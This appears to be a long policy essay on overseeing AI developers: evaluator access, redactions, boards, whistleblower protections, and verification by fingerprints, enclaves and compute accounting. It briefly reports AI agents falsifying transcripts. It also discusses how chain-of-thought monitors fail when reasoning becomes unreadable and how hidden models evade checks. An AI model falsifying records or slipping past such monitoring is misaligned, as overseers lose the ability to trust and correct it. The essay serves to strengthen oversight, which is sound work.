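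The argument for limiting assessors' access has some merit. Apollo does not need the whole company's messages to examine whether a training process rewarded bad behaviour, and restricting each assessor to what it needs is ordinary security practice. Internal discussion can also reveal valuable methods, as the 2023 breach at OpenAI showed.

But Apollo also has to judge whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. The official record will contain only the incidents that somebody recognised and reported. An engineer may have mentioned something odd to a colleague in a chat and then forgotten it. OpenAI could let assessors search only the messages about particular incidents, which would protect most of its research discussions. An assessor also needs to involve management before talking to an unlisted employee. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR freely,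 so a lack of industry standards does not explain this requirement.

So OpenAI has not yet kept its promise of "employee-level access" in any ordinary sense of the term. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi also quotes, still considers the four agreements reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. They may produce important findings, particularly METR's work on the large training run. OpenAI could quickly expand a pilot that lasts weeks or months, but it could also quickly end one without breaking the contract.

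### Evaluators with other business

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. The companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

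This appears to conflict with the evaluators' letter. The direct payment is probably the smaller problem, because public companies also pay the accountants who audit them. The joint business group gives Accenture a separate reason to want Anthropic to do well and to stay on good terms with it. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, because an auditor may be reluctant to upset a client that buys other services from it.

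Faculty might still do excellent work on its planned tasks, which include testing models and assessing whether they behave as intended. Accenture's size could also help with the shortage of evaluators. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Readers would have more reason to trust a favourable report from Accenture if an evaluator without business ties could repeat part of the work.

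Goodfire has a different possible conflict of interest. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a future sale could still make it cautious about criticising a potential buyer. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like technical help than an audit, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

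Nonprofits have fewer commercial ties. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That funding lets METR walk away from a bad contract without going bankrupt, but METR would still lose the access its research requires, which no donor can replace. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, although METR approved the final text.

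### What a reader can learn from a missing passage

Suppose an evaluator works at Larkspur, the invented developer whose internal model is called L7. Larkspur monitors L7 by reading its chain of thought. The evaluator discovers that a new architecture lets L7 do part of its reasoning in a form humans can't read, and that the monitor now catches 60% of staged attacks instead of 90%. Larkspur removes the whole passage about these findings from the public report on the grounds that it contains confidential information about the architecture.

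What readers can work out depends on what the evaluator may say about the removal.

| What the evaluator may say | What a reader can infer | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The monitor probably still works well | Nothing |
| "Larkspur removed one passage." | It could be a trade secret or a weakness | Almost nothing |
| "It concerned architecture and matters to our conclusion about monitoring." | The conclusion rests partly on hidden evidence, and a regulator should ask to see it | Something about L7's design affects monitoring |
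| "Readers who saw it would trust the monitor less." | The monitor is weaker than the published evidence suggests | The design may make reasoning harder to read |

OpenAI told Reuters in general terms that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, which guarantees little more than the second line. Apollo's terms seem to allow the fourth, because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR's terms at Anthropic are probably similar. Each extra sentence helps the public but also gives a rival a slightly better hint about the architecture, so Larkspur could plausibly object to the last version on security grounds.

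Larkspur would do better to publish the fall from 90% to 60% and redact only the explanation. A rival would learn that the monitor got worse but not how to build L7, and an attacker would not learn which attacks succeed.

A promise not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable does not settle this dispute, because Larkspur has two motives for removing the passage, which is embarrassing and also contains a secret. The evaluator could ask whether Larkspur would have removed the same details if the monitor had improved. If Larkspur had published a rise in the detection rate the year before, it would have trouble explaining why the fall was confidential. METR has applied a similar test to Anthropic's redactions, asking whether the missing information mattered and whether removing it was justified. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) also tries to mark each conclusion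 that draws on non-public evidence, so that readers can see which parts of the assessment they have to take on trust.

If evaluators may complain publicly about redactions, readers can also learn something from a report that contains no complaint. Suppose that 30% of reports have lost something important to redaction. If evaluators may not mention the loss, a reader of any one report should assume a 30% chance that something important is missing. If evaluators may mention it and do so in 90% of such cases, the chance for a report with no complaint is (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4%. If they complain only half the time because they fear losing access, the chance is about 18%. With a redaction statement like the one METR put at the top of its Hugging Face report, readers don't have to interpret the absence of a complaint.

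None of this helps with information the evaluator never received. If Larkspur had put architecture off limits from the start, as Anthropic has with METR, the evaluator might never have learned why the detection rate fell, and there would have been nothing to redact. A company with something to hide is therefore better off refusing access than redacting. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, which guards against this more directly than any rule about redaction, provided Apollo knows which questions to ask.

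## Boards, employees and whistleblowers

A developer can withhold information about a subject from outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done with model architecture. Its directors and many of its staff can still learn about that subject without the information leaving the company. The White House Accord calls for a board committee as well as outside evaluation.

### What directors can see and do

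OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where a director may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A director could ask for an unreleased model's test results, the logs of its use, or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and the company could not normally cite trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. The board can also act on what it learns by stopping a project or dismissing the chief executive, whereas METR can only publish its concerns.

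A right to inspect records does little for directors who don't know what to ask for. Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on what executives tell them, and most of what a board reads comes from management. In 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria long before, but board minutes showed no discussion of them. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead in 2019 because the directors seemed to have had no system for hearing about food safety. An AI developer's board has the same duty to set up reporting on the company's main dangers. The duty is easy to meet, though, since a shareholder who sues has to show that the directors hardly tried.

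### OpenAI's committee

In June 2024 OpenAI described its Safety and Security Committee as "led by members of our board and safety leaders from the company", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members but left that September. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the business.

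According to a statement by Delaware's attorney general on OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the business but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

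The foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. But at the time of the restructuring, Altman and every other member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, so the decision to remove any of them would have rested largely with those same directors.

The power to halt a release also does not cover a model that OpenAI never meant to release, like the one most of the Hugging Face attackers were running. The committee would have to use its broader power to require safety measures for such a model, and someone would first have to tell the committee that the measures were needed.

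### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors strike that balance, so a member of the public harmed by a bad decision could not.

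The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the other two interests. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors but, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to replace directors until the board did so. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which says that no trustee has a financial stake in the company.

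Trustees have less access to company information than directors do. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trustees' right to advance notice of certain key actions, which is much narrower than a director's right to inspect records. A trustee might not hear of a dangerous internal model unless a director mentioned it. Sending METR's unredacted findings directly to the trustees would give them a source that management does not control.

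The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. The post predates the 2026 share structure, which gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. If stockholders can still override the Trust by an ordinary vote, the founders could block an attempt by outside investors, but they would also be best placed to override it themselves.

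Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are both directors, could lose a fortune if the company paused its use of a valuable model for a long time. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each of them, so they would not meet the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That doesn't mean they would hide a danger, and Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Mythos Preview off the market, but it is a good reason to have someone else hear the bad news. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of two outsiders, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors, under an exemption for companies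 with a controlling shareholder.

### What OpenAI's board was not told

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts later reports that he had misled one director into believing that fellow director Tasha McCauley wanted Helen Toner off the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he thought Altman had misled executives.

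In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working.

The last charge is the most serious for anyone relying on boards, because a board with wrong information about safety processes cannot supervise them, whatever its legal rights. ChatGPT's launch, by contrast, may have seemed too minor to mention, since OpenAI saw it as a modest research preview. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that worries about product safety or security did not drive the dismissal. The review also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate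 removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. They published almost no evidence, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that they reinstate him and resign. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Microsoft had offered jobs to those who left. Confidentiality is usually an advantage for boards, but it hurt these directors because staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and accusations they could not examine. If an independent evaluator had seen and confirmed the evidence, the directors might have kept more support without publishing it.

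### How many employees know

Misuse is harder to hide when many people inside a company know about it. Suppose each employee who knows about a misuse has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If the company limits that knowledge to 20 people, the chance falls to about 33%, and with five people it falls to about 10%.

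Need-to-know rules give employees only the information their own work requires, so fewer people know about an internal deployment and each of them understands less of it. One engineer may see a jump in computing power without knowing what it is for, while another sees unusual training data without knowing who ordered it, and neither has enough to report.

AI labour has a similar effect. An AI agent is not a possible whistleblower unless someone has trained it to report misuse to a person the company's leaders do not control. None of the agents that METR studied after the Hugging Face attack alerted a human. A person still supervises when Claude leads a research task at Anthropic, but someone who gives a general instruction and checks the result sees less of the work than an engineer who wrote the code.

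A Senate bill introduced in September could lead companies to further restrict what employees know, while giving legislators more information. It would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, limit access and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A supplier would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, and the Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the House and Senate armed services committees.

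A company can restrict access to its methods and still let staff see who controls its models. If all technical staff could see which accounts can change a model's instructions and whether anyone has switched off its monitoring, hundreds of people could notice if an executive tried to use a model without monitoring.

### The right to warn

Employees who know about a danger may be afraid to mention it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

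That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws were no help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

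- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff criticise the company openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. An employee could publish a valuable method in good faith and be wrong about the danger. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The request also matters much less once a company has an anonymous route that works.

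### What the law protects

California's SB 53 enacted some of the letter's proposals. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share their reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. This gives the board some information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's willingness to share it.

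| | What an employee may disclose | To whom | If the evidence is a trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter (a request, not law) | Concerns about risk | The board, regulators and an expert body, then the public if that fails | Reveal no more than necessary |
| SB 53 (in force) | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | No company contract or policy may prevent the report |
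| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Security lapses that could allow theft, breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company | A confidentiality agreement could not remove the protection |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (in force since 2016) | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no protection from dismissal |

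None of these laws protects an employee who gives a trade secret to a journalist, and they don't clearly protect one who gives it to METR unless the company has approved the conversation.

Whistleblower protections also leave a gap when the danger is real but legal. SB 53 might protect an employee's job, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law. A developer could therefore threaten to sue over the disclosure. A court might well reject the claim, but the threat could be enough to keep an employee quiet.

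Suppose an engineer at Larkspur, the invented developer, notices that nobody is logging the chief executive's use of L7. SB 53 may not cover her if she maintains databases. If it does, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the missing logs contribute to a catastrophic danger or that Larkspur has broken SB 53, perhaps by ignoring its published safety framework. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the first standard as much too high because it excludes any danger short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. They prefer the federal bill's "substantial and specific danger", a phrase that courts have long applied to government whistleblowers without requiring a catastrophe.

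Senator Chuck Grassley introduced that bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to open debate on that bill failed in July, 50–46. On December 1, Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were still working out what to attach to the final version. Both proposals face the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

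Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company sold shares to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Lying to investors about the company's safeguards might count as such fraud, even if the underlying danger broke no other law.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The Wall Street Journal reports that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood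 Research. OpenAI dismissed all three. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, gives the date as October 1.

A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (full statement in The Indian Express, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

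The researchers call these reasons pretexts and deny leaking anything. Their stories differ:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, on which Greenblatt was working for METR. He used both the company's Slack and Signal to talk to him. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
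- **Balesni** had been urging companies not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had OpenAI's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt about this, and removed company secrets before sharing his proposal.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, and Financial Express quotes her account that she had asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this at once.

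OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. A new architecture is one of a developer's most valuable secrets, and investigators cannot check what someone sent in disappearing messages. The company also could not publish detailed evidence of a leak without risking further disclosure. But it could have given each researcher written reasons in private, and the three say it never explained in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI's explanations are also hard to reconcile. Its spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not approved but was not the sole reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

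The public does not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or what the deleted messages contained. Greenblatt denies giving reporters any confidential information. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member, but it is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the dismissals. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct, retaliated against critics, or did both. The case resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking too, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

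The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from METR. It has not withdrawn, and the two organizations signed an agreement in November. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop talking to evaluators, which is harder to check because people who stay silent leave no record. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to evaluators.

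### A rule for talking to evaluators

A written rule for approved contacts could have prevented much of this dispute. For each evaluator, it would list who may talk to them, which subjects are off limits, which channels to use and who can approve an exception in writing. Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal, and Balesni could have produced the authorisation he says he had. The rule would not have helped Wang, whose problem was an email account the company had failed to disconnect.

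Anthropic's terms with METR contain part of such a rule, because staff can discuss anything outside the excluded categories without permission. OpenAI's list of approved contacts is also clear, but anyone not on it is safer saying nothing.

The channel should keep a record, because a saved conversation can prove an employee's innocence as easily as their guilt. But few employees will use the channel to complain about a manager if managers can read the record whenever they like. An outside lawyer could hold the messages and open them only when the company makes a specific allegation.

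Employees need a separate way to raise concerns about subjects they cannot discuss with outsiders. Under Anthropic's rule, Balesni could not have discussed new architectures with METR, and those were exactly what worried him. He could take that concern to a board safety committee, which can hear every detail without a secret leaving the company. The rule should say that employees may always go to the committee, and that management needs the committee's consent to dismiss anyone who has recently done so.

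## Checking claims without revealing secrets

Directors, evaluators and employees can check a developer's claims only by seeing some of its secrets, and any of them might leak what they saw. Some researchers hope to avoid this risk with technology that proves one fact about an AI system and reveals almost nothing else. Arms-control negotiators have faced a similar problem since at least the 1920s.

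### Inspectors who learn too much

A state that promises to limit its weapons has to let others check, but inspectors looking for forbidden missiles may also learn where to target an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a bargain in which one state gets a better settlement in return for not arming, and another state monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

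In the model, monitoring deters secret cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished, *S* is the two states' combined gain from the deal, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs. If λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and δ is rounded to 1, monitoring must catch at least a third of attempts. If *G* doubles to 100, monitoring must catch at least 89%.

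Security concerns limit how much monitoring a state can accept, and a deal is possible only if that limit is above the minimum needed to deter cheating. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit, and two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Negotiators can therefore make progress by reducing what inspectors learn as well as by improving detection.

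Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

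The United States and the Soviet Union did better in the 1980s. The Americans first proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Narrower inspections made the treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

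AI looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worst when the thing to be limited is small, resembles something harmless and is kept near other secrets. A hidden model can run on the same chips as a commercial one, and the records of its use may be stored near the company's training methods. A trusted third party could in principle solve the problem by reporting only whether the rules were being followed, but both sides would have to believe that nobody had compromised it.

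### A warhead nobody looks at

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing that number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts their marbles. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. He cannot work out how many marbles came from the bags. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, she would escape detection only if Bob left that pair uncounted, a one-in-ten chance.

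For a warhead, neutrons replace the marbles. An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead due for dismantling is real, but a neutron image would reveal its classified design. In the version Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos, the host secretly loads two sets of detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. After exposure to a genuine warhead, the negative and the image add up to the same count in every detector, apart from random noise, so the inspector can look at every detector without learning anything about the design.

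The host might try to cheat by loading one set with the negative of a fake. The inspector therefore chooses at random which set to use on the warhead under test and which on a reference warhead. A cheating host has a 50% chance of going undetected once and about a 3% chance of going undetected five times in a row (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03).

In computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and others later showed that such a method could compare objects without revealing sensitive information.

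The method proves that two objects match, but somebody must already have established that the reference warhead is genuine. A country could also pass every test while keeping undeclared warheads elsewhere. AI verification has the same two limits. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) suggests using the idea to compare other confidential data, and comparison is also the easiest check to run on an AI model.

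### Fingerprints of model weights

A developer can calculate a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from a model's weights just as it can from a written report. An overseer cannot reconstruct the weights from the hash, but changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, as long as whoever calculated them used the real files.

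Software companies have used hashes for decades, so this part needs no new technology. Connecting a fingerprint to a test result is harder when the developer won't share the weights and the tester won't share the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that does this with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The enclave takes in the weights and the test, then publishes a signed statement that a model with this fingerprint got this score on this test. When the developer later puts the model into use, another enclave checks the fingerprint and runs the model only if it matches. It can also attach a signed statement to each answer so users can confirm which model produced it.

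The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves. It produced under two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model's weights to fit it in, which changes the fingerprint, so they designed a step in which an enclave certifies that the compressed copy came from the original. The compressed copy also did slightly worse on tests, so an overseer would be judging the original by a weaker version. Enclaves on newer GPUs could avoid much of this slowdown and compression.

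### Tests that neither side can read

An evaluator who sends test questions through a developer's ordinary interface reveals them to the developer, which might train its next model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test in which the evaluators kept their questions secret and Google kept the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite secret. The questions, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, came from a reserve that no model had seen. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

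The enclave in this test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Such systems rely on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The hardware encrypts everything in memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending anything confidential, each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it has approved.

Companies may also want to hide parts of their code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages if an automatic check shows that the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out. The evaluator would then know, without learning how the model works, that the hidden code could not copy the questions.

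The Google test did not fully achieve this. Removing all of Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. Outsiders also could not rebuild part of the system to check it. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the enclave's report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, but an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have needed a different arrangement.

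Still, this was a big advance on a 2024 pilot in which the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of data. The next step is to run the largest models, which need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than hardware speed.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chipmaker, because anyone can check the mathematics. But they are far slower, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems that hinder practical use, including the lack of common benchmarks.

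Sealed tests also work best for questions where both sides can agree on a program in advance. METR, by contrast, followed up a discrepancy that nobody had planned to look for and discovered that OpenAI's agents had falsified transcripts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests that human evaluators or AI agents could run repeated tests inside a secure system, but warns that using humans would make confidentiality harder to protect.

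### Structured transparency

Fingerprints and enclaves are tools for what *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls structured transparency, meaning arrangements that enforce rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a sniffer dog can indicate that a bag contains no bomb without revealing what else is inside. The paper divides the problem into five parts and illustrates each with a mailed letter. The last column applies them to AI.

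| Part | In a letter | In a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | Neither side sees the other's weights or questions |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive facts out | Nobody can work out the questions or methods from the result |
| Input verification | The signature | A fingerprint identifies the weights |
| Output verification | The wax seal | A signed record shows which test ran |
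| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the rules alone |

The framework helps explain why confidential disclosure is so often difficult. Someone who receives a document can copy it, and a document that contains a useful fact often contains sensitive ones too. Giving everything to a trusted overseer creates another party who might misuse it. The framework does not prove anything by itself, and how much trust is still required depends on the tools used.

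Anthropic faced a bundling problem when it redacted METR's evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because sharing that evidence would also have revealed other information. In principle, a secure enclave could run an agreed calculation on Anthropic's internal records and release only the estimated speed-up, so a second evaluator could check the arithmetic without reading the records. But a calculation agreed in advance could not settle how to interpret the more ambiguous evidence.

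Someone also needs to oversee the rules for these checks. If a chief executive chose every question that evaluators could ask, the executive could exclude any that might expose a problem, and even perfect encryption would guarantee honest answers only to the rest.

### Larkspur deposits a fingerprint

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer, calculates a fingerprint of L7 on March 3, the day it starts using the model internally. It gives the fingerprint to a regulator and an evaluator, who record the date. In June the evaluator tests a model inside an enclave. The enclave calculates a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and includes that fingerprint in the signed result. The two fingerprints match, so the evaluator knows it tested the model Larkspur declared in March.

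This already prevents Larkspur from passing off an older, safer model as L7. If an accident happens in September and a court orders the company to hand over the March version, investigators can check that they have received the right file.

The match does not prove that Larkspur's staff are using the declared model.

| What Larkspur might do | Would the deposit reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Submit a weaker model for the June test | Yes |
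| Retrain L7 in April and keep the old file for testing | Only if someone also checks the fingerprint of the model that staff use |
| Give L7 new tools or standing instructions | No, unless the deposit covers those too |
| Turn off logging for the chief executive | No |
| Give L7 a secret loyalty before March 3 | No. The fingerprint would match the compromised model |
| Run a stronger model, L8, and tell nobody | No |

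Larkspur could solve the problem in the second row by running its internal service in enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues propose for public models. Any employee could then see which model had produced an answer. Frequent retraining would complicate this, because each new version would need a new fingerprint and perhaps a new test. The company might deposit fingerprints automatically and test a random sample of versions.

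Tools such as fingerprints and enclaves don't help with L8, because a fingerprint can identify only a model that somebody has deposited and an enclave can test only what somebody puts into it. A plotter would gladly let evaluators examine L7 as thoroughly as they liked if that stopped them from asking about L8. These tools are much better at showing that a known model is what the company says it is than at exposing hidden power.

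### Counting the computing power

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than files. Compute accounting therefore uses chip activity to look for undeclared models. A developer declares everything its chips have done, a verifier confirms the declared jobs, and the two compare the total with what the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to prove that no hidden training run took place, since there is no room for one if verified work fills the whole capacity of the data centres.

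Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions:

1. Did the declared jobs happen as described?
2. Did they follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else?
4. Are there other data centres?

Fingerprints and enclaves help answer the first two questions, but the third and fourth are the ones that matter for L8. A developer that wants to cheat will look for whichever question the verifier is worst at answering.

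Small errors in the accounts can hide a large model. Suppose Larkspur has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and says it uses 40% of that capacity. That comes to about 10^26 operations a month (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds). If it actually uses 44%, Larkspur has about 10^25 unreported operations a month. In ten months it could secretly train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

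The verifier could prevent this by assuming that the chips reach 50%, but then even an honest Larkspur could not account for a fifth of its supposed usage. Baker and colleagues suggest helping companies reach the assumed efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another source of error. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that a company declares as 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest company could hide other work by claiming that it was repeated operations.

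Verifiers could also monitor the chips directly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one GPU and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a detector to recognize the current when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and to flag anything different. The detector caught all 188 bouts of hidden training in a day of test recordings, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

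That is a strong result for one chip and a very small model. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need a way to combine readings or ignore brief alarms. The detector also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making those recordings, the detector may later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

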